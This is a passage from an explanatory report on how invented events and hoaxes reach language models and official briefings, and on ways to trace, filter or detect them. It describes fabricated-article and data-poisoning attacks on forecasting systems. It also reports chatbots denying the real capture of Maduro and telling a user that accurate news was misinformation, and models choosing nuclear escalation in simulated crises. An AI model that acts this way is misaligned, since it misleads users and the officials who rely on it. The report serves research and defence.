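Some answers may have no single source. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of them right. The filter probably missed some mentions, and the test was multiple choice, so a model could do well by favouring common answers. A model can also infer a fact from related ones. An invented battle with invented commanders would be harder to infer than the capital of Poland, so its sources should be easier to isolate.

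Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested that more favourable case. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on made-up facts, such as the outputs of nonexistent functions, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact, then counted how many of those documents each method ranked at the top.

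When only one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than five of them. The success rate of a second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. This is a serious weakness for tracing propaganda, which often appears in many versions. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

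Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way these methods average over a whole document, when only a few words in it state the fact. The standard measure of error also plays down exactly those words once the model has learned them. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word, then

standard gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

where the log-odds gradient comes from a different measure of error, −log(p / (1 − p)). If the model is 99 per cent sure of a word, the standard gradient for it is a hundredth of the log-odds one. A name that the model has learned thoroughly therefore almost vanishes from the score.

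The researchers switched to the log-odds version and counted only each document's highest-scoring words. Across six methods, the share of source documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate set of real facts, they used the log-odds version of TRAK to choose documents, removed them and retrained the model. Its accuracy dropped by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when they used the original version, so the change also improved TRAK's estimate of which documents affected the model's answers. They tested only answers one token long, and they don't know how to choose the number of words to count when the true sources are unknown.

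Keyword search did well throughout the tests with made-up facts because each fact included a distinctive name. It would probably also be the best way to look for an invented ship or commander. However, it finds pages that mention the name whether or not they affected the model.

### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can also build tracing into the model. Liu and colleagues mention 2024 work by Khalifa and others, who trained models to cite documents from their pretraining data. The developer attaches an identifier to each document during training, then teaches the model to give the right identifier along with its answer. Outsiders can't add this to a finished commercial model. The model predicts the identifier like any other output, so it can be wrong, and somebody has to open the document to check.

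Claims are easier to trace when a chatbot searches the web, because it can link to the pages where it found them. If a linked page is a copy of a copy, the reader still has to find the original. An answer that links to nineteen copies of one report provides no more evidence than an answer that links to one.

### What filters would remove

Developers could try to keep invented events out of the training data, which would reduce the need for tracing. They commonly filter web text by address, quality and duplication. None of these filters checks whether an event happened, so they affect a disclosed scenario, a forged story and a copied claim differently. No study has compared the filters on these three kinds of text, so the table gives the effects expected from how each filter works.

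| Filter | Disclosed scenario | Forged story | Claim copied to other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking listed addresses | Stays, since the publisher is reputable | Goes if the site is on the list | Stays on every site not listed |
| Scoring quality | Stays, and may score well | Stays if it reads like professional news | Stays if the copying page is well written |
| Removing duplicates | Loses repeated copies, perhaps including the labelled one | Shrinks to fewer copies | Stays wherever the wording has changed |

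Removing duplicates from training data can remove the label that identifies a story as fiction. Suppose ten sites carry the same extract from a war scenario and only one introduces it as fiction. A program that treats the ten pages as near-copies and keeps one at random will discard the labelled page nine times in ten. Having fewer copies should still make the model less likely to absorb the story, but it also makes the story harder for investigators to detect, because models mainly recite text that is repeated in their training data.

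A filter for fiction would remove more scenarios, but also a lot of text that developers want to keep. A forecast of a war over Taiwan may contain the best public account of the forces on each side. Labeling the text instead of removing it would preserve that information, provided the model learned to use the label.

### Signed content records

Publishers can attach a tamper-evident record to the files they release. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It combines the fingerprint with a statement of who made the file, when and with what tools, then signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is valid and that the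 fingerprint still matches the file.

If *Le Point* signed all its videos, a viewer could see that the forged one lacked the magazine's signature. This would help only if the viewer knew to expect a signature, because most content on the web is unsigned.

A valid signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. A digitally signed edition of Lewis's novel would pass the check even though its 1.4 million deaths are invented. So would a signed recording of the prank call to Samantha Power, since the voice really was Power's. A publisher could include the word "fiction" in the signed statement, but that statement is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a blog post or a program extracts plain text for training.

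### The silver mine at Kashin

An invented claim can go unnoticed for a long time even when the record of its publication is almost perfect. Wikipedia logs the account and time of every edit, yet an editor known as Zhemao added imaginary Russian history to Chinese Wikipedia for years before a reader noticed the hoax. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that Zhemao created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, amounting to several million words.

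Yifan, a fantasy novelist looking for ideas, came across an article on a great medieval silver mine at Kashin. It described the soil, the refining process and the wars between the princes of Tver and the dukes of Moscow over the mine. The article's statements are checked one at a time below.

| Statement or source | Does the thing cited or named exist? | Does the claim hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Kashin is a town in the Tver region | Yes | Yes |
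| Tver and Moscow were rivals in the Middle Ages | Yes | Yes, and the rivalry was often bloody |
| Peasants discovered silver at Kashin in 1344 | The town does, the mine does not | No |
| About 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen worked there | No | No |
| A footnote supports the account of medieval mining methods | Yes, it is an academic paper | No, the paper is about automated mining in the 21st century |
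| A Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's history of Russia supports other passages | The Russian history does, the translation does not | No |
| The editor has a degree in Russian history | The account's profile did | No, Zhemao later admitted to having only a high-school education |

The mining footnote would pass an automatic test for dead links or invented titles. To catch the error, someone has to read the paper and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which quotes a report by VICE World News, adds that some other citations gave pages or editions that didn't exist. Yifan discovered this by checking the references and asking Russian speakers. He also noticed that the Russian versions of the articles were shorter or missing, which is odd for articles about Russian history.

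Other editors had trusted the articles partly because Zhemao seemed to have support. Wikipedia's investigation found that Zhemao controlled at least four accounts that vouched for one another. Editors had also chosen an article Zhemao contributed to, on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, as one of the encyclopedia's best, and it then appeared in English, Arabic and Russian. Through circular reporting, any invention in it would have looked like agreement among four encyclopedias, even though all four versions went back to one person.

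Press coverage also needs checking, because reports disagree about when the false edits began. Sixth Tone reports that Zhemao started in 2010 by embellishing the life of a corrupt Qing dynasty official and added the Russian material from 2012. The report that Slashdot quotes gives the same total of 206 articles but says Zhemao wrote them "since 2019". The longer period is better supported because it matches Wikipedia's investigation. One of the accounts had edits from 2010 but came under Zhemao's control only in 2019, which may have caused some of the confusion.

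The dates given for the mine also conflict. According to one report, peasants found the silver in 1344, but according to the other, Moscow tried to seize the mine as part of wars that began in 1305. Zhemao may have contradicted the earlier story, or a journalist may have merged the real rivalry with the imaginary mine.

The first version of Sixth Tone's article misspelled Kashin and treated the real town as invented, along with the mine. Its journalists learned of the mistake from a Russian news site, which they read in machine translation. Mixing fact with invention can therefore lead people to reject the facts too, and a model that learned to reject everything connected to a known hoax would make the same mistake.

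By 17 June 2022, Wikipedia's editors had deleted most of the articles but kept a few that others had improved. They warned that false information might have spread to other sites. Deleting the articles didn't remove copies that web archives had already saved, so models may have been trained on text that presents the mine as history. The press reports appeared months before ChatGPT and contain no test of a model. A test now would be hard to interpret, because a current model has probably also been trained on text about the hoax.

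### What publishers of scenarios can do

Someone who publishes an imaginary war can't control who quotes it, so the most useful precaution is to make each passage recognisable without its title page. *AI 2027* does this to some extent by calling its leading AI company OpenBrain, which is not the name of any real developer. If a sentence about OpenBrain is quoted elsewhere, a search for the name leads back to the scenario. But Lewis's most quotable sentences are about Donald Trump and Moon Jae-in, and a search for those names brings up mostly real news.

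Authors who want real leaders in the story could invent a distinctive name for something else that appears throughout, such as a military operation, a treaty or a ship. The name would also help researchers, who sometimes plant unique strings in training data and later test whether a model can produce them. An invented name creates a data void, as the story of the Danish pilot did, but here the publisher can fill the void first with a page explaining that the name is fictional.

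Publishers can also put the label in the body of the text, where it is more likely to survive extraction than in a header or footer. Repeating it in each chapter would keep it closer to the events when software splits the text into pieces. Sales pages and press releases need the label too, since Penguin's description of Lewis's book presented the attacks as real. Publishers can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but DFRLab notes that crawlers can ignore it, and it doesn't cover reviews and extracts on other sites.

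There is little evidence that any of this changes what a model believes. The notices that Slocum and colleagues put at the top of their documents barely weakened belief in plausible claims, though the researchers did not try repeating a notice beside every claim. The admissions in the bixonimania papers did not stop chatbots from repeating the papers' claims either. There is a stronger case for giving an invention a distinctive name, but only as an aid to tracing. Keyword search works well for claims with distinctive names, so the name makes the invention easier to find after a model has repeated it.

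## Does a model's confidence show that an event was invented?

Lower confidence from a model could warn readers of an invented event faster than tracing the claim to its origin would, but only if the model's confidence is a good guide to truth on that subject. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain.

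Two scores are in common use, and lower is better for both. For the Brier score, let p be the confidence in an answer and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

For the expected calibration error, an auditor sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

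expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model gives five answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets four right, then gives five at 60 per cent and gets three right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the first group and matches it in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. For the Brier score, the first group adds 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 and the second adds 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. Dividing the total of 2.05 by ten answers gives 0.205.

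### A good average can hide one bad subject

Now suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95 per cent confidence and 950 are right. Its expected calibration error is zero. But 40 of the answers are about one invented crisis, and all 40 are wrong, so the model is overconfident by 95 points on that crisis. The other 960 answers are right about 99 per cent of the time, so the model is underconfident by about 4 points on those. The two gaps cancel because all 1,000 answers are in the same confidence group.

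The Brier score is 0.0475, the same as it would be if the 50 errors were spread over 50 subjects. Neither score shows that the errors are concentrated. Calculating the gap separately for each subject would reveal this, but only if the auditor included the crisis in the test and knew that it was invented.

A second model gives the same answers but puts only 5 per cent confidence on the 40 about the crisis.

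| | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence on every answer | 0 points | 0.0475 |
| 5% confidence on the crisis, 95% elsewhere | 4 points | 0.0115 |

The second model is far more useful to anyone asking about the crisis, but its expected calibration error is higher, so a government that chose between the two models by that measure alone would choose the less useful one.

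### Why confidence follows the text

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain that when a model gives one kind of statement too much probability, scaling that probability down reduces its prediction error, so training tends to make the correction. But training measures that error against text rather than events. If 90 per cent of the relevant text treated an invented skirmish as real, a model that matched the text would give a probability of about 90 per cent that the skirmish happened.

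The mathematical proofs in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. The paper separately discusses errors that models copy from their training text, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". One proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

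That result implies that a model is more likely to be wrong about facts that are rarely mentioned. It is likely to get a real skirmish wrong if only one local newspaper reported it, while an invented skirmish on hundreds of websites is repeated as often as a well-known fact. A model's uncertainty might therefore lead an analyst to doubt the real skirmish rather than the invented one.

Later training can weaken calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for GPT-4, a 2023 model. It was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards preferred answers, but less well calibrated afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) partly blames human raters, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

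Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which studies why models answer when they should abstain, reports failure rates from 13 to 43 per cent across ten open models.

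Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 90 per cent, each error loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure should then abstain, because answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. At 95 per cent, the average score for answering rises to 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

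This would discourage guessing, but a model that has learned an invented crisis from its training text isn't guessing. Based on its confidence, its expected score would be half a point for each answer about the crisis, but it would lose nine points every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise points out that wrong answers aren't always random guesses, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions.

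### Would an invented story survive related questions?

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that a model can abandon even an answer it had given every time. They collected 995 questions that Qwen3, an open model, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8 per cent. In one case the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other participants in the conversation favoured him.

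Xu and colleagues suggest also asking about neighbouring facts, such as other parts of Viana's career. If q is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and q₁ to qₘ are the shares for m related questions, then

neighbour-consistency score = q × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always answers the main question correctly but gets four related questions right 100, 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time scores 0.36^(1/4), or 0.77. If it always gets even one of the four wrong, it scores zero.

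To test the score, the researchers used it to rank facts that each model had answered with perfect agreement. They then exposed the models to other speakers who gave wrong answers or talked about a tempting alternative. The table gives the resulting fall in accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Highest-scoring 35% of facts | Lowest-scoring 35% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
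| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The score therefore helps predict which correct answers a model will keep. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also helped in nearly every setting, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made it easier to mislead.

None of this tests whether an event happened. The researchers used only true facts that do not change over time, and they scored the related answers against a verified key. Nobody has such a key for a disputed event, so a checker could only test whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A detailed invented story would probably do well on that test, because its author has already made the parts agree. Some of the neighbouring facts in Lewis's novel are also true.

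The closest experiment used openly fictional future events, none of them wars. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, had language models generate elections, disasters and economic crises dated 2030 to 2035, then corrected inconsistencies by hand. In one event, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan and causes floods in Okinawa. They trained three small open models on 542 facts from 29 such events, using 210 synthetic news articles and a large set of practice questions with good and bad answers.

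Afterwards the models gave answers that fitted the fictional world 65 to 79 per cent of the time. Some questions linked several facts, and others were about consequences. A simpler form of fine-tuning reached only 12 per cent, so this kind of coherence may depend on exercises that ordinary web text doesn't include. But Slocum and colleagues found that documents alone could get a model to use a false claim in related tasks.

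Zheng and colleagues also asked 258 questions that the models had no way of answering, such as the exact temperature during an invented hurricane. Llama 3.1 declined 83 per cent of them, slightly more than before training, although Olmo 3 declined less often than before. Llama could therefore decline questions about details it had never read while readily answering others about disasters that never happened. Probes of a model's activations have a similar weakness, since they failed on many of the plausible recent events that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

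A stricter check would use questions that the invented story does not answer. If missiles had destroyed American cities in 2020, later census figures and election results would reflect it, and a model's training data includes plenty about both. This check would not work for events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Early reports of a real attack often disagree about casualties and timing, so a coherence test could rate an invented attack as more credible than a real one.

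Developers can also train a model to be coherent. Xu and colleagues taught 100 new facts to Qwen2.5 and trained it to give the same answers whatever the surrounding context. Its accuracy averaged 60.6 per cent when the context was misleading, compared with 33.4 per cent for the best ordinary method. They warn that someone could use the technique to protect false information against correction.

### Does the answer disclose conflicting evidence?

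Instead of measuring the model's confidence, a reader can compare its answer with the documents it retrieved. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, automate this. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The first score is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The second is the average, over all claims, of

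contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

An answer that admits the disagreement should score lower, because a carefully qualified claim can agree with both sets of documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether the documents conflicted in 93 per cent of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the test's own labels.

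They then had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write reports on 100 contested subjects. When the documents disagreed, between 51 and 54 per cent of the claims took one side. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts barely changed this, and the most detailed instructions raised Qwen's figure to 56 per cent. The method may partly explain these results, because "A reports X" followed by "B reports Y" can count as two one-sided claims.

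Showing a model the conflicts did help on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Among questions with conflicting documents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. In another example, a model correctly answered that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore but not to import or sell it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

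The method gives every document equal weight, which limits its use against propaganda. If there are nineteen copies of a false report and one denial, the second score for that claim is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, close to the ideal of zero. In a data void with no denial, both scores are zero and the invention looks uncontested. A published fact-check would at least make the first score show a conflict, provided the chatbot retrieved it. Removing duplicates before scoring would make the second score more informative.

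### Real events that chatbots deny

A model that rejects every surprising report will reject real news too. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, an editor at WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had done this. The magazine's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Gemini confirmed the capture and cited 15 sources. Claude first answered that it had no information after January 2025, then searched the web and summarised the morning's news.

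Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes ChatGPT as adding that sensational headlines and social media misinformation can cause "confusion". ChatGPT thus told a user who had read accurate news to suspect it.

WIRED called such answers "expected behavior", because that version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center, disagrees. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the centre asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the software that decides when to search. By 5 January there was also more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have responded to the publicity,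 but neither would justify a flat denial without a search. Perplexity told WIRED that its own system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so given it fewer computing resources.

The way a model judges unfamiliar news may explain the form of the denial. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers gave a model 800 machine-written false claims about eight events of which it had no reliable knowledge, and asked for the basis of each verdict. For events such as the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, the model reported having no reliable basis for its verdict on 55 to 63 per cent of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum the figure was 17 per cent, because the model could recognise the pattern of older conspiracy stories about the forum. News of a sudden raid on a foreign capital also resembles an internet rumour,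 so a model that relies on such resemblances would tend to reject it. The researchers did not test real surprises of this kind.

The denial soon led to more false text. In *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, a blog post published the day after the raid, Irshad (2026) described WIRED's test as an experiment with a "fictional event" and called ChatGPT's denial factually correct. A chatbot that retrieved this page would find support for the claim that the capture never happened. A page that calls an event "fictional" therefore doesn't prove that the event was invented.

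Searching did not always stop chatbots from doubting real events. In Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), ChatGPT drew on news reports but still called the capture speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), published in April on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, contains a conversation in which ChatGPT still denied the capture. One conversation can't show how common the problem was by then. Grok's claim that Zohran Mamdani was not New York's mayor, recorded by Full Fact, looks like the same kind of error.

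Chatbots have made the opposite mistake about other shocking events. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026) tested whether chatbots would fill gaps with plausible inventions when asked about the American and Israeli strikes of March 2026, including the reported death of Ayatollah Khamenei. According to the article, one of the three supplied fake news.

### Trading one error for the other

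Without search, making a model more sceptical about recent events may only lead it to deny real events instead of accepting invented ones. Suppose a model is asked about 50 real and 50 invented events, all after its knowledge cutoff and all equally surprising. Nothing in its weights separates the two groups. If it affirms four-fifths of the events in each group, it accepts 40 inventions and denies 10 real events. If it is made more sceptical and affirms only a fifth, it accepts 10 inventions and denies 40 real events, which is still 50 errors. It can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then the user learns nothing about the events.

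ChatGPT wrongly treated the absence of a report as evidence. How much an absence proves depends on where the model looked. If an event that never happened leaves no reports, then finding none multiplies the odds against the event by 1 ÷ (chance of finding no report if it did happen). The percentages below are illustrative.

| Where the model looks | Chance of finding no report if the event happened | Effect on the odds against it |
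|---|---|---|
| Training data that end before the event | 100% | None |
| News search two days after the capture of a president | 0.1% | Multiplied by 1,000 |
| News search for a skirmish at a remote border post | 70% | Multiplied by 1.4 |

Search can therefore reduce both errors for major events, but it helps much less with obscure events, where data voids are common.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search helps with real news. For two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots the date and asked them 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Four of them (two Gemini models, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) were right more than 90 per cent of the time. With search turned off, accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 per cent. The test was easier than ordinary use, because BBC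 stories are easy to find online, users rarely state the date, and accuracy was about 16 points lower in a later check where chatbots had to answer in their own words.

Failures to find the right source caused more than 70 per cent of the errors. In another 8 per cent, the chatbot retrieved evidence but relied instead on its own reasoning or earlier knowledge, as ChatGPT apparently did in Republic World's test. Models can also make too little use of what they are given. When Zheng and colleagues used several retrieval methods to supply facts about their fictional future, Llama 3.1 declined to answer 73 per cent of the time, partly because those methods often missed the relevant facts.

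Search offered much less protection when the question itself contained an invention. Suzgun and colleagues changed details of real news stories and asked chatbots about the altered versions. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on accurate questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these, and the most vulnerable accepted the invented detail 64 per cent of the time. The chatbot that detected the most false premises, 80 per cent, came second in overall accuracy. The most accurate chatbot overall detected 59 per cent but was better at finding the right story. A developer who wants a chatbot to report surprising news and also reject inventions therefore has to test both abilities.

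Retrieval works better when the system also compares the dates of the pages it fetches with the date of the alleged event. Perplexity's denial described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was true but did not cover January. A system that set aside pages older than the alleged event would not have treated that as evidence against the event. The same comparison would show that the 2020 attacks in Lewis's book were invented, because the book came out before they were supposed to have happened. It would not work for an undated extract that someone posted in 2021, or for a forged news story with a plausible date.

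## What follows for models that advise policymakers?

A fabricated event can mislead an official indirectly, through a language model's summary. By June 2026, about 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's internal site for commercial chatbots, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. The site already offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Three million people can now use the site, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

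By late September, the Pentagon's chief AI officer was reporting that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million of the site's users are "power users", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and that staff across the department now use StateChat. In July 2026 the department published a guide for other agencies based on that experience (Smith, 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*).

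User counts don't show what people do with the chatbots. Pentagon officials told the press about using them to draft reports to Congress. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA program that summarises openly available material and answers questions about it. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, write that many early uses look administrative, but that governments are increasingly exploring models for analysis, planning and decision support. They add that governments and vendors both have reasons to conceal the most sensitive uses, so the public record probably covers the use of models for recommendations least.

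Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover any summary a language model writes for the decision-maker beforehand.

### How a false report could pass through a briefing

Suppose an anonymous social media account falsely claims that one country's soldiers killed four of its neighbour's border guards at a remote crossing. Six websites rewrite the claim, and a week later a minister's office asks a model for a briefing on the border.

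| Stage | What the text might say | What it no longer shows | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved page | "Four guards died in Tuesday's attack, local sources said" | That all six sites took the story from one account | The developer of the search tool, by grouping copies, or an analyst who opens the links |
| Summary | "Several outlets report that four guards died" | Which outlets, and where they got the story | An analyst who compares the summary with the pages |
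| Assessment | "The killing of four guards suggests a test of the neighbour's defences" | That the deaths are only a claim | A regional specialist, or embassy staff who can telephone the border district |
| Recommendation | "The minister should offer the neighbour surveillance equipment" | The alleged attack | The minister or an adviser, by asking what the advice rests on |

The words "several outlets report" disappear when the model moves from summarising to assessing, and the deaths become a premise. The effect on the advice can be large. Suppose hostile intent would be 70 per cent likely if the attack had happened and 10 per cent likely if it had not, and that the reports justify only a 20 per cent belief in the attack. Then

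P(hostile intent) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

A model that takes the attack for granted will put the probability at 70 per cent instead of 22.

Several people would probably read the briefing before the minister, who has the most power to act on the false report and the least information with which to doubt it. Their review would protect less than it seems to. If four reviewers worked independently and each caught half of all invented events, one in sixteen would get through. If the last three saw only text that no longer mentioned the source, and assumed that the first had checked it, half would get through.

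The finished briefing can then become a source. If another department's model searches government files, it will find the killings reported in an official document, under a ministry's name instead of an anonymous account's.

Pozniak and Sania propose testing models on separate foreign policy tasks instead of giving each model a single score. For research, they would check whether a system records its sources and marks uncertainty. For detecting signs of escalation, they would also check whether it preserves caveats. Very little published work does this. They searched 79,954 papers and other records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of those used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments may have done classified evaluations that such a search would miss.

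### What studies of models' advice have varied

Rivera and colleagues published a widely cited early experiment in 2024. Five models played out a 14-day crisis, responding to one another by choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

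The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI then built a larger test of models' advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They inserted different countries into these to make 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

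A second benchmark from the same two organisations tests newer models on nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran each of 9,514 prompts, based on 151 scenarios, five times on eight models. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when advising North Korea. Three models did so more often when the prompt added that the crisis threatened the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

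The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An official who asks once therefore sees one of several answers the model might have given.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tests models as national leaders instead of advisers. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

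GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the number of games was small and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too.

Neither CSIS benchmark varied whether the events in a scenario had happened. The models had to accept the description and choose a response. Payne's simulation randomly replaced some of a player's chosen actions with more aggressive ones, and the opponent could not tell that these were accidents. The opponent might misjudge the motive, but the action did occur within the game. These studies therefore show how a model responds to a crisis it has been told about, but not whether it would notice that the crisis was invented.

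In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 battlefield problems based on real conflicts since 1945, then removed some of the details or replaced them with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 out of 1 with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the details were missing, and to 0.48 when 40 per cent were replaced by conflicting reports.

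The comparison suggests that the conflicting reports did more damage than the loss of information alone. Li and colleagues found that models tended to follow one version and ignore the contradiction. But the decisions were tactical, countries' names were removed, and three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, did the scoring.

### What happens when the news is false

Two forecasting studies from late 2026 varied whether the news was true. Their systems search for articles about a question, such as whether a government will change a policy, and then estimate a probability. Policy briefings often depend on the same kind of estimate.

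In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), researchers gave a simple forecasting system a single fabricated article. The article reversed 74 to 82 per cent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. When the researchers instead added the article to a news archive, systems that ran their own searches found it in about 90 per cent of runs and changed their forecasts at least as often as the simple system did.

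Asking the model to check the article did not solve the problem, because the model identified the fabrication but also called nearly half of the genuine news fabricated. A combination of defences discarded two-fifths of the genuine news that the system retrieved, withheld more forecasts, and needed 48 calls to the model instead of one. A ministry might accept these drawbacks for a decision about sanctions, but probably not for a routine morning summary.

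*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested the effect of several fabricated articles at once. The table gives three of its examples. The correct answer to each question was no.

| Question | Market's estimate | Forecast without false articles | Forecast with five false articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the cryptocurrency company Tether be insolvent in 2025? | 9% | 15% | 95% |
| Will China lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June? | 1% | 15% | 85% |
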